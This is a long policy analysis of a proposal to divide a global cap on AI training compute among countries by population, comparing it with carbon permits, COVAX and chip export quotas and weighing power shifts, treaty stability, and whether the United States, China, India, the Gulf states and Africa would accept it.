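Trading equal carbon entitlements would give very different results. The world emits roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels. China accounts for about 32% of this, the United States 13%, India 8% and sub-Saharan Africa 2%. If emissions were capped at their present level and entitlements, shared equally per person, traded at $50 a tonne, China would pay around $285 billion a year and the United States $170 billion. India would receive about $185 billion and sub-Saharan Africa $265 billion, or $200 a person. China would be the largest payer under the carbon rule but a modest recipient under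 the compute rule, and sub-Saharan Africa would receive about 30 times as much from carbon as from compute priced at $1 an hour.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2014 report on mitigation also cites economic modeling studies, some of which estimated substantial payments between countries under a global carbon market with rules for sharing the burden of cutting emissions. The amounts depend heavily on the cap and the price, as they do for compute.

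Posner and Sunstein (2009), in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?*, doubt that equal shares are a good way to help the poor, since direct aid could be better targeted. They argue that population is a poor guide to need and that nothing guarantees governments will spend the proceeds on their citizens.

Their objection applies to compute too. Italy, which has few known AI chips, would receive close to $6 a head, about the same as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Malaysia, which is much poorer than Italy, would pay $0.3–0.8 billion a year if its data centres did an average amount of training. The poorest countries would still gain the most relative to their incomes. In Congo, where income is roughly $700 a head, $6.33 is nearly 1% of it, while in Italy it is a negligible share. The poorest countries would also use few of their own permits, so their people would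 receive nearly the full amount if the permit price held up and their governments passed the money on.

Carbon and compute also differ in ways that affect the market. Every country burns fuel, so a carbon market would have many buyers. A country that sold carbon permits might have to give up some coal power, whereas most sellers of compute permits would give up nothing they could currently use. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but one run of 10^27 FLOP may be far more dangerous than a thousand runs of 10^24, even though both need the same number of permits. Christoph concedes this when he writes that "compute is not harm".

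Rasmussen would also like large emitters to pay for their past emissions eventually, but he would negotiate that separately to avoid delaying a deal. The compute rule has no similar charge for past training. American companies would need no permits to keep using models they trained before the cap, so they would start with a large advantage they had not paid for.

A trained model also lasts longer than the electricity from a coal plant. India would receive a single payment of $690 million for the permits used for the Texas run, and its companies might then pay the developer for years to use the model.

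## How the division would change the balance of power

Without trade in permits, the rule would reverse the present ranking of the United States and China. The United States now holds about seven times as much compute as China. Under the rule, China could train with four times as much as the United States, and India with about 5% more than China. If American developers could buy permits from other countries, they would keep much of their training at home.

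Other estimates of the American lead are close to this one. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay in Freedom Frequency, puts it at roughly seven times, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine.

However, the division would put China ahead only in training. In the illustration, China has 2 million H100-equivalents. It could use its full training entitlement of 1.02 million by moving some chips from inference, which would leave 0.98 million for running models. The United States would train with 0.25 million and have 14.15 million left for inference. Its lead in inference would therefore double, from about 7 to 1 to about 14 to 1.

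Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, a ninefold lead in compute would let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. It could also put several AI defenders against each Chinese AI attacker. The rule would leave this advantage in place until Chinese models became so much better that having more AI workers no longer made up for the difference in quality.

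### Blocs and the position of India

The United States and its main allies have less than a seventh of the world's people. BRICS, a group that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, has nearly half. The figures below count its ten members as of 2025, which include Indonesia, Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran.

| | Share of world population | Present share of AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States, EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan | 13.6% | 72–90% |
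| BRICS | 47.8% | 10–28% |
| All other countries | 38.6% | 18% or less |

The ranges in the last column are wide because Epoch AI's public summaries do not show how the 18% of compute outside the United States and China is divided.

BRICS would come within a few points of a majority of all training rights, but India and China would hold nearly three-quarters of its total, and they are rivals with a disputed border. If India pooled its entitlement with the American group, that group would have 31% and the rest of BRICS 30%. So India would have bargaining power beyond its 17.8% share, and both sides would have reason to offer it chips.

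Dividing AI compute by population would raise the effective number of countries holding it from a little under 2 to about 14. This standard measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each country's share. It gives the number of countries with equal shares that would be just as concentrated.

### How many states could train a leading model

The largest known training run is Grok 4, by xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. With the cap at 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP a year, a run of that size takes

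5 × 10^26 ÷ (7.5 × 10^28) = 0.67% of the cap,

which is the entitlement of about 55 million people. On the United Nations' projections, 26 countries have at least that many, from India down to Kenya. Myanmar narrowly misses. Today nearly all the training compute behind notable models belongs to developers in two countries.

Most leading models may now need much less compute than Grok 4 did. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of those models advanced the state of the art. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use the entitlement of 11 million people, and nearly 90 countries have populations that large. The next generation may need much more, though. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on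 the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's next big run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The table gives the count for each size of run, and repeats it for a cap ten times tighter.

| Size of run | People needed, cap at present training | States | People needed, cap at a tenth | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 11 million | nearly 90 | 111 million | 15 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 55 million | 26 | 553 million | 2 |
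| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 166 million | 8 | 1.66 billion | none |

Under the tighter cap, only India and China could repeat Grok 4's training run on their own. The United States, where Grok 4 was trained, would be entitled to 3.15 × 10^26 FLOP, which is too little for another such run. If the United States and the allies listed above pooled their entitlements, they would have just enough for two such runs a year.

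These counts assume that a state uses its whole entitlement for final runs. If experiments take four-fifths to nine-tenths of research compute, as assumed earlier, developing a model like Grok 4 takes five to ten times as much compute as its final run. Under the present-level cap, four states (India, China, the United States and Indonesia) could develop such a model if it took five times as much, and only India and China could if it took ten. A state that copied published methods could skip many of the experiments, so more states would be able to follow the leaders than to lead.

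Under a fixed cap, the number of states able to train frontier models would also fall quickly, while more states could train models as good as today's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the number of states able to train one would fall from 26 to four after one year and two after two years. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, about 70 states could train a model as good as Grok 4 a year from now.

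### Less concentrated power, or more places for an accident

People who fear concentrated power would see the 26 states as an improvement. American data centres now do enough training in a year for more than a hundred runs the size of Grok 4, and AI is doing more and more of the work of building AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes an unresolved dispute about whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage if models could build their successors without human help, or whether the effects would arrive gradually. If the advantage is decisive, the present distribution would leave one government or company with power that nobody else could check. Under the rule, no country would have more than 18% of the world's training.

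But companies, not countries, train most models. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times China's whole stock in the illustration. If the rule counted compute by location, Google could build or rent data centres in India and train models there under India's entitlement. Training would then spread to more countries, but the same few companies would still control it. India would gain some bargaining power, because it could refuse or set conditions. A tight cap further weakens the case that division would spread power, since it would replace one dominant country with two.

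The opposite reading treats every additional capable state as another place for a disaster to start. Suppose each state that trains leading models has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, through an accident or on purpose. With two such states the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 2%. With 26 it is

1 − 0.99^26 ≈ 23%.

Newcomers might also be less careful than today's leaders. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, which raises the risk of catastrophic accidents.

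A defender of the rule could answer that if the danger comes from each run, the number of runs matters more than the number of states. The cap would allow 150 training runs the size of Grok 4's if it weren't divided among countries. Divided by population, with no trade or pooling, it would allow only 101, because small countries' shares wouldn't cover one run and larger countries would have some compute left over, but not enough for another. India and China together could do 51 runs and the United States six. Eleven states, including Germany, Iran and Kenya, could do exactly one each.

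We can't infer much about the actual risk from the 23% or the fall to 101 runs, because nobody knows the chance of catastrophe per state or per run. The per-run ceiling described at the start would address the worry about wider access more directly. There is no equivalent remedy for concentrated power, because a ceiling by itself would leave the leading country's share of training intact.

Training that needs little compute is a problem for both sides. backslashN points out that Plan A would make new training methods public, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If leading models take less than 10^26 FLOP, about 8,000 H100s could train one in a year, and a site that size would be far easier to hide than the giant data centres in the published lists. Nesov is less alarmed. He replies that the risk depends on how much compute the truly dangerous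 abilities require, and thinks that a model as good as Claude Fable 5 might still need 10^26 FLOP even with the latest methods. Secret training of this kind would be a threat however the treaty divided the cap.

### What the rule leaves in place

To use its entitlement, a country needs chips that American companies mostly design and Taiwanese factories make. Those factories need lithography machines to print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. By population, Taiwan would be entitled to 0.28% of the world's training compute and the Netherlands to 0.22%, but either could still cut off most of the supply of new AI chips.

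China has the strongest chip industry among the countries that would gain, but it is well behind the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. It finds that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projects that they will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Volume is a bigger problem than quality. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. China's leading AI developers have never used mainly Chinese chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

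Export controls would also remain unless the treaty removed them, and the United States has just tightened them. Rhodium Group describes a Commerce Department rule from November 2026 that stops Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres, which earlier controls had allowed. It also requires licences for exports to five more countries where diversion is a risk, most of them in South-East Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

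Rhodium Group has also projected how much American policy could change the hardware gap with China. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent:

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, if Chinese chip production grows quickly | Gap in 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells China access through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
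| Enforces strict controls | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled mix of the two policies is more likely than either one alone. Even in the case most favourable to China, the United States would have three times as much hardware as China in 2030, but the population rule would limit the United States to a quarter as much training as China.

Ethiopia shows how a country could have a large entitlement and no way to use it. With 1.7% of the world's people, it would be entitled to about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP of training a year, enough for two final training runs the size of Grok 4's. Using it all would take 100,000 H100-equivalents running all year. At the import prices used earlier, the chips alone would cost $2 billion. Ethiopia would also need as much power as a fair-sized town, a seller, and permission from the US government, and the treaty would oblige nobody to provide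 any of these. Huawei makes too few chips to supply Ethiopia instead. Renting chips in Malaysia would not help, because the training would count against Malaysia's entitlement, which is already too small.

A lack of money would hold back richer countries too. Kyle Chan, testifying to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, said that both limited capital and limited access to chips constrain Chinese laboratories. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

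Grid connections also take time. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and concluded that getting power quickly matters more than getting it at a low price. In their model, a one-year delay costs a hypothetical 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, and doubling the price of electricity would cost it less. India ranks fifth among the countries they compare and would rank second if it could build a year faster. It looks much better placed than most countries that would gain compute to turn its entitlement into working chips.

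American companies would keep the models they already have. Wang puts their lead over Chinese laboratories at six to nine months, and Chan at several months or more. The companies would soon lose that short lead if they stopped improving their models, but the existing models would still be useful for research and for writing training data.

Some skilled staff would probably move. An analysis of papers at a leading AI conference, cited by TIME, found that China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, though many of them end up working in America. Wang says they come for higher pay, talented colleagues and access to much more compute. The rule would remove the compute advantage for anyone who trains models. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 model had never left China to study or work, so a Chinese laboratory with more compute would not need to wait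 for researchers to return.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* contends that China's larger population cannot make up for its shortage of compute. Better algorithms could in principle do so, but they leak quickly between companies and countries, and researchers need compute to find them. Dividing compute by population would favour China in this research, since it could run four times as many experiments as the United States, though American laboratories could copy much of what the Chinese ones found.

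Countries also differ in how well they use their compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policy as aimed more at efficient models and wide adoption than at winning a single race.

### Arguments for keeping the lead

Most American writing on compute recommends the opposite of an equal division. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the countries that host data centres will shape who controls AI and what values it reflects. They want democracies to pool their land, power, capital and supply chains, because they think even the United States cannot build the necessary infrastructure alone. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, advises the US government to enforce export controls more strictly and to offer other countries useful AI applications to reduce their desire for frontier compute of their own. Anthropic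 wants democracies to lead in AI and urges them not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

All three treat hosting or controlling compute as a source of political power. A supporter of the population rule would agree with them about that, but not about who should have that power. The coalition's case is weaker if "democracies" means only the rich ones. The United States and its main allies would get 14% of training compute under the rule, but adding India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa would raise that to 38%, more than twice China's share.

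Parrack's position is less obvious, because he wants American developers to slow down. He argues that the United States can cap its research on frontier models without losing its main advantage, because it is years ahead in compute and only a few months ahead in research. He estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could give up some of that speed for safety and security and still keep pace.

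Dividing training compute by population would remove the advantage his argument depends on. China would receive four times as much as the United States, which, by the same conversion, would let it do research about twice as fast.

### What happens when the follower gets more compute

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two rival countries pause frontier AI. Both would be better off pausing together than racing, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Inspectors can deter cheating if they are likely enough to find it while the other country still has time to respond. Better monitoring costs more, so the agreement can hold only while the monitoring it needs costs less than each country gains from cooperating.

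The time available to respond depends on how fast the follower can catch up. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to learn as the gap closes. With the payoffs and monitoring costs Gan assumes, the agreement needs a catch-up time of at least 6.9 months.

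Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme would go faster the later it began. The time it would need to catch up falls to 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and to 5.7 months if it starts after two. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

Gan also gives a formula for a follower that relies entirely on its own research. If it is six months behind and has r times the leader's compute, then at the start of the pause

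catch-up time in months = 17.3 × ln(1 + 0.293 ÷ √r).

The formula uses a square root because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. The table applies the formula to several values of r, and its monitoring column compares each case with Gan's main example.

| Follower's compute | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed |
|---|---|---|
| About a seventh of the leader's, as China has now | 10.0 months | 1.2 times |
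| Half | 6.0 months | 2.0 times |
| Equal | 4.4 months | 2.7 times |
| Four times | 2.4 months | 5.1 times |

With a seventh of the leader's compute, the follower is slow enough for an agreement to begin. With equal compute, it is too fast at the monitoring cost Gan assumes, but halving that cost would be enough to allow an agreement. If the follower had four times the leader's compute, the cost would have to fall to about a third of Gan's figure. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the thresholds.

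The last row does not describe China on the day a treaty took effect, because the treaty would not move any chips. A government that cheated would use whatever chips it had, regardless of its entitlement, and China would still have about a seventh of the American stock. The agreement would become less stable only as China bought or built enough hardware to match its larger entitlement while American companies stopped adding hardware. Export controls would slow that process, and if American companies kept investing in inference, they would have a large reserve of chips that could return to training if the treaty broke down.

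China could also overtake the United States without cheating, because the rule allows training to continue. In Gan's model a pause keeps the gap between the countries fixed. Under the population rule, American training would fall to about 6% of its present level, and Chinese training could rise to 24% of the present American level. On Gan's square-root assumption, American progress would slow to 24% of its present speed and Chinese progress would run at 49% of it. A six-month Chinese lag, which equals about five months of progress at today's American speed, would then disappear in

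5.07 ÷ (0.486 − 0.241) ≈ 21 months.

The estimate assumes that the cap stays fixed, that laboratories within each country pool their compute, and that ideas do not spread between the two countries. If American ideas kept reaching Chinese laboratories, China would catch up sooner. If American developers bought permits for as little as 0.8 million H100-years of training, about a fifth of what they would have lost, the two countries would train at roughly the same rate and the United States would keep its lead.

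## Whether governments and publics would accept it

A government has reason to sign a treaty if it expects to do better with the treaty than without it, so a country that would gain from the rule today might still refuse if it expects to catch up without it. A treaty could work without a country that has few chips, but it would fail if a country with many chips kept training outside it, or if a chip supplier sold freely to countries that hadn't signed.

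Governments are unlikely to accept the population rule. The United States would lose the most and could block the treaty alone, and most of the countries that would gain have little to threaten the United States with.

| | With no treaty | Under the rule | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% of AI compute | 4.2% of training rights, plus any it can buy | Very high |
| China | About 10% of compute, with limits on the chips it can import | 17% of training rights, with the same limits on chips | High |
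| Taiwan | Fast-growing chip exports | 0.28% of training rights, and perhaps slower exports | High for new chips, low for existing ones |
| Gulf states | Very large data centres planned with American companies | Under 1% of training rights | Low, unless they host training for outsiders |
| India | A small but growing share of compute | 17.8% of training rights | Low at present |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1% of compute or less | 16% of training rights | Very low |

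### American opposition

The rule would take away the American lead in AI, which President Donald Trump says he wants to keep. Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later, after a summit with Xi Jinping, he ruled out combining the two countries' efforts. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also compared warnings about AI to what he called "hoaxes", such as climate change.

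The United States is very unlikely to accept a 94% cut in its training rights, since its officials have opposed much weaker proposals. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 objected to international bodies creating any framework for AI governance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). That September, the United States objected to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes as a platform for yearly discussions. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

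The administration has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A week later, however, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in November the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither the dialogue nor the military agreement requires the United States to reduce its AI training.

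A later president might support a treaty but would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, so 34 senators could block it. Permit trading would replace most of the loss with payments of perhaps $36 billion a year, but senators would then have to defend sending money to foreign governments, including China's, every year.

Superville and Tang report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Their support might help win acceptance for a general limit on training, but it doesn't show that they would accept a rule giving India more than four times the American share.

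### China and Taiwan

At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's request is compatible with almost any division of compute, or with no division at all.

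China's seven-point gain compares its entitlement with what it has now, but the Chinese government would also think about what it could have in a few years without a treaty. In the illustration, China trains with 0.6 million H100-equivalents and would be entitled to 1.02 million. If its training grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with worldwide chip sales, it would reach that limit in

ln(1.02 ÷ 0.6) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 0.58 years,

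or about seven months. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, because of export controls, it would take about 16 months. After that, a fixed cap would hold China back too. The Chinese government might still accept, because the rule would hold the United States back so much more, but its reason for signing would then be the American loss and not its own extra training.

China would probably also want concessions on chip imports. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips were already straining relations around the Shenzhen summit. Easier imports might well be worth more to China than a larger compute entitlement.

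China would also have to consider that endorsing equal shares per head for compute would make it harder to reject them for carbon. Equal emission rights per head would have suited China in 1990, when it had about 21% of the world's people and 11% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. Today it would pay more than any other country under such a scheme.

There is also no obvious way to split the robot caps in *AI 2040*'s Plan A between the United States and China. A per-head limit would cut China's lead, and the United States would object to a limit based on present numbers. For compute, the United States would lose from a per-head limit and China would object to one based on present numbers. If the two governments negotiated both caps together, applying either principle to both would give each government one win and one loss. That might make a joint deal easier than a deal on compute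 alone, although the two wins would hardly be of equal value.

**Taiwan** has much more at stake as a chip manufacturer than as a trainer of AI. Its entitlement would cover only about 17,000 H100-equivalents of training, while a binding cap would probably slow the growth in demand for new chips. A treaty would need Taiwan's cooperation to track those chips, but Taiwan depends on American support for its security, so it would be unlikely to sign, or refuse to sign, against American wishes.

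China claims Taiwan and would object to its joining a compute treaty as a state. Counting Taiwan's 23 million people in China's total would barely raise China's entitlement, but no government in Taipei could agree to it. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and a compute treaty could try something similar.

### Gulf states, India and Africa

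The Emirates' training entitlement would cover about 8,400 H100-equivalents, a tiny fraction of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. They would have good reason to stay out unless countries could trade permits. With trade, they could train on 100,000 H100-equivalents all year by buying extra permits for about $800 million, at $1 per H100-equivalent per hour, which they could easily afford. Saudi Arabia would be less constrained. Its population share of the whole stock would be around 84,000 H100-equivalents, more than the first phase of Humain's project but far less than the country has announced.

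Neither could stop the United States and China from reaching an agreement. But if either stayed outside it, developers could move training there, so the major powers would have to include it, compensate it or cut off its supply of chips.

India would gain more training rights than any other country, but its officials have been asking for voluntary sharing instead. At the New Delhi summit, Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian civil servant, presented Maitri, a platform through which countries could share compute, data and models. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) reports that he called it voluntary and non-binding. Garg said most countries want "agency in AI" as well as access to it. That is close to the spirit of the population rule, but Maitri would not limit anyone's training.

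India's national AI programme is making more than 38,000 AI chips available as public infrastructure. Even if each were as powerful as an H100, that would be about 1% of the 3.6 million that would be India's share of the illustrative stock. At $1 an hour, India could earn $6.7–9.4 billion a year from the permits it didn't need, enough to buy 38,000 H100s several times over. India would clearly prefer the rule to no treaty, provided it didn't lose access to American chips by supporting the rule.

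For **African** countries, the gap between what the rule offers and what people are asking for is enormous. Shikoh Gitau, who runs a technology company in Kenya, told the same meeting that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year (hours of work by one AI chip), rising to 7.5 million over three years. She said the continent has about 5% of what it needs. Under a cap equal to present training, sub-Saharan Africa alone would be entitled to

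0.16 × 6,000,000 × 8,760 ≈ 8.4 billion H100-hours a year,

more than 3,000 times her figure. About 285 chips running all year would supply 2.5 million hours. Even if her index missed 99% of the real need, the region would use only about 3% of its entitlement.

African governments would gain mainly from selling permits. If sales were banned, renting 2.5 million hours of computing, for roughly $5 million a year, would do more for African developers than the entire entitlement. Other speakers at the meeting were sceptical even of providing more hardware. Martin Tisné, France's envoy for public interest AI, warned of data centres that stand unused for lack of local data and skills. Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, questioned whether poor countries should put compute before basic electricity.

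### If governments came to fear AI

The calculation changes if governments believe that uncontrolled training could cause a catastrophe. A limit is then worth having even for a country that loses from the way it is divided. Roughly, a government should accept if

reduction in the yearly chance of catastrophe × cost of the catastrophe > yearly cost of the treaty.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the United States a tenth of one year's national income, or about $3 trillion. A permit bill of $36 billion would be worth paying if the treaty reduced the chance of that catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points a year. If the catastrophe cost a full year's income, a reduction of 0.12 points would be enough. This calculation leaves out the strategic harm of losing the lead in training, which American officials would probably consider much larger than the bill.

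Finke expects governments to care less about sovereignty the more they believe in large-scale risk, and gives nuclear weapons as an example. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and governments later accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have found intolerable. Some governments already talk about AI as a large-scale risk. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, speakers warned that its misuse could pose an existential threat, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*.

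Fear gives governments a reason to cap compute, but not to divide the cap by population, because most ways of dividing it would make the world equally safe. A frightened American government would prefer to allocate rights by present holdings, because its developers could then keep most of their share without paying anyone. China would lose only $3.7 billion a year in permit sales under that rule, so the United States could offer China more than that in money or chips and still save around $30 billion. Such a deal would leave out India, Indonesia, Nigeria and the other countries that the population rule is supposed to help. Finke's own scenario assumes that China and the NATO members sign first and then pressure everyone else.

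The nuclear precedent is also discouraging for equal shares. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them, and every other country that joined promised not to acquire them. In return, the five offered help with civilian nuclear power and promised to negotiate disarmament. Fear was enough to make most countries accept a limit, but the limit favoured those that already had the technology.

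### The losers' complaint about fairness

American companies would have a serious objection even if their government signed. Unlike the atmosphere, AI chips were built and paid for by companies, which invested under laws that let them train models. The rule would give most of the rights to train models on those chips to people who took none of the financial risk.

A defender could reply that companies did not earn the permits' value by buying chips, because permits are valuable only when there is a cap. If governments halved the amount of training and permits sold for $2 an hour, giving the United States 72% of them free would be a gift of about $38 billion a year.

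This reply seems right about the value of the permits, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Owners could train freely before the treaty and would be worse off afterwards, which supports compensating them for chips they bought before they could have known about the rule. In the illustration, those displaced chips would be worth at most $65–110 billion, and companies replace chips after about five years, so the claim would not justify a permanent 72% share.

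Another defence of equal shares is that everyone bears the risks of advanced AI, including people in countries with no data centres. This supports giving everyone a say in how much training takes place, and perhaps payment for the risk. It gives less support to an equal right to train. People who live near a polluting factory can reasonably demand less pollution or compensation, but few would say that each of them has a right to run a factory. The argument therefore fits tradable permits, which countries that do no training could sell, better than shares that cannot be traded.

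Perhaps the best argument for treating training compute like carbon emissions is that the world may be able to absorb only a limited amount of dangerous training, and no company created that capacity. The comparison holds only if the danger depends on the total amount of training. If a few very large runs cause most of the danger, a limit on the size of each run would be a better rule.

Defenders can also object that shares based on present holdings reward whoever bought chips first. This objection is strong where American policy kept other countries from buying them. It would be unfair to fault China for not buying more H100s when the US government forbade their sale there. The objection is weaker for Italy, which was free to buy as many as it liked.

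Equal shares are only one of several principles for dividing an environmental limit. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister, 2021), a study for the Swiss government, lists responsibility, capability, equality and sovereignty, and calls the choice highly normative. For compute, a rule based on responsibility for past training could leave the United States with less than the 4.2% it would get by population, while one based on sovereignty would protect its existing share. The fairness arguments therefore support considering people outside the leading countries and giving existing owners some compensation, but they don't show that population is the correct formula.

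### Emission rights, vaccines and chip quotas

#### Carbon

The case for equal emission rights goes back at least to 1991, when the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain published *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They were replying to an American institute that had ranked India and China among the countries most responsible for global warming. They proposed dividing emission rights by population instead, which would have given India, with about 16% of the world's people, plenty to spare.

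Governments have never agreed to divide greenhouse gas emissions by population. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for industrialized countries as percentages of what each had emitted in 1990: 8% less for the European Union, 7% less for the United States, no change for Russia and 8% more for Australia. Countries that had emitted the most therefore kept the largest allowances. Developing countries had no binding limits. Before the negotiations ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also binding developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

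The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States, but only after Russia ratified it in 2004. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialized countries to account for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for 36% and Russia for 17%, so the protocol could not reach the threshold if both stayed out. A compute treaty with the same 55% threshold could not take effect without the United States, because all other countries together hold only 28% of the world's compute.

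The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the problem by letting each country set its own emissions target instead of applying a formula. Nearly every government joined, but the United States has since left twice.

The arithmetic helps explain why equal carbon shares failed. Kulionis and colleagues cite a limit of 395 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. That is about 51 tonnes for each of the 7.8 billion people alive in 2020. The average American, emitting roughly 15 tonnes a year, would have used up that allowance in less than three and a half years, while the average Indian's allowance would have lasted more than 25. *Historical Evolution of Global Inequality in Carbon Emissions and Footprints* (2020) notes that cumulative emissions are even more unequal than current ones.

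Dividing training compute equally by population would require a deeper cut from the United States than dividing carbon emissions the same way. If world totals stayed at their present levels, the American share would be about a third of current American emissions, but about a seventeenth of current American training compute. But a limit on training would directly affect far fewer voters, because a few companies do most AI training, while every household and business uses energy.

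#### Vaccines

COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, divided a valuable resource by population. Each participating country was to receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20% of its people. The organizers planned to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. They delivered the billionth in mid-January 2022 and had delivered nearly 2 billion to 146 countries and territories by the time the programme closed at the end of 2023.

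Rich countries had bought most of the early supply directly from manufacturers, so COVAX could divide only the doses it managed to get. India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, halted vaccine exports in spring 2021 to deal with its own outbreak. By the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Governments accepted the population formula partly because no country had to give up doses it had already ordered. The formula applied to new doses that COVAX bought or received as gifts. The compute rule would require much more of governments. COVAX also shows that a right to a fair share may not be worth much while someone else controls supply. Ethiopia would face this problem if it tried to buy 100,000 H100s.

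#### Chips

The United States has tried to ration AI compute by country. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Most other countries had the same limit of 49,901 H100-equivalents each through 2027, according to Harithas's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

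Population played no part in the limit. For India it came to one chip for every 30,000 people, and for Singapore one for every 120. The table compares it with the rule's division of the whole illustrative stock:

| | Diffusion Framework | Share by population |
|---|---|---|
| India | 49,901 | 3.6 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 49,901 | 84,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 49,901 | 28,000 |
| Singapore | 49,901 | 14,000 |

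Countries with more than about 21 million people would have done better with a population share than under the basic limit. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents were exempt, and a company that met strict security conditions could install up to 320,000 by the end of 2027 despite the limit. But the site planned at Jamnagar would have needed 22 times India's basic limit.

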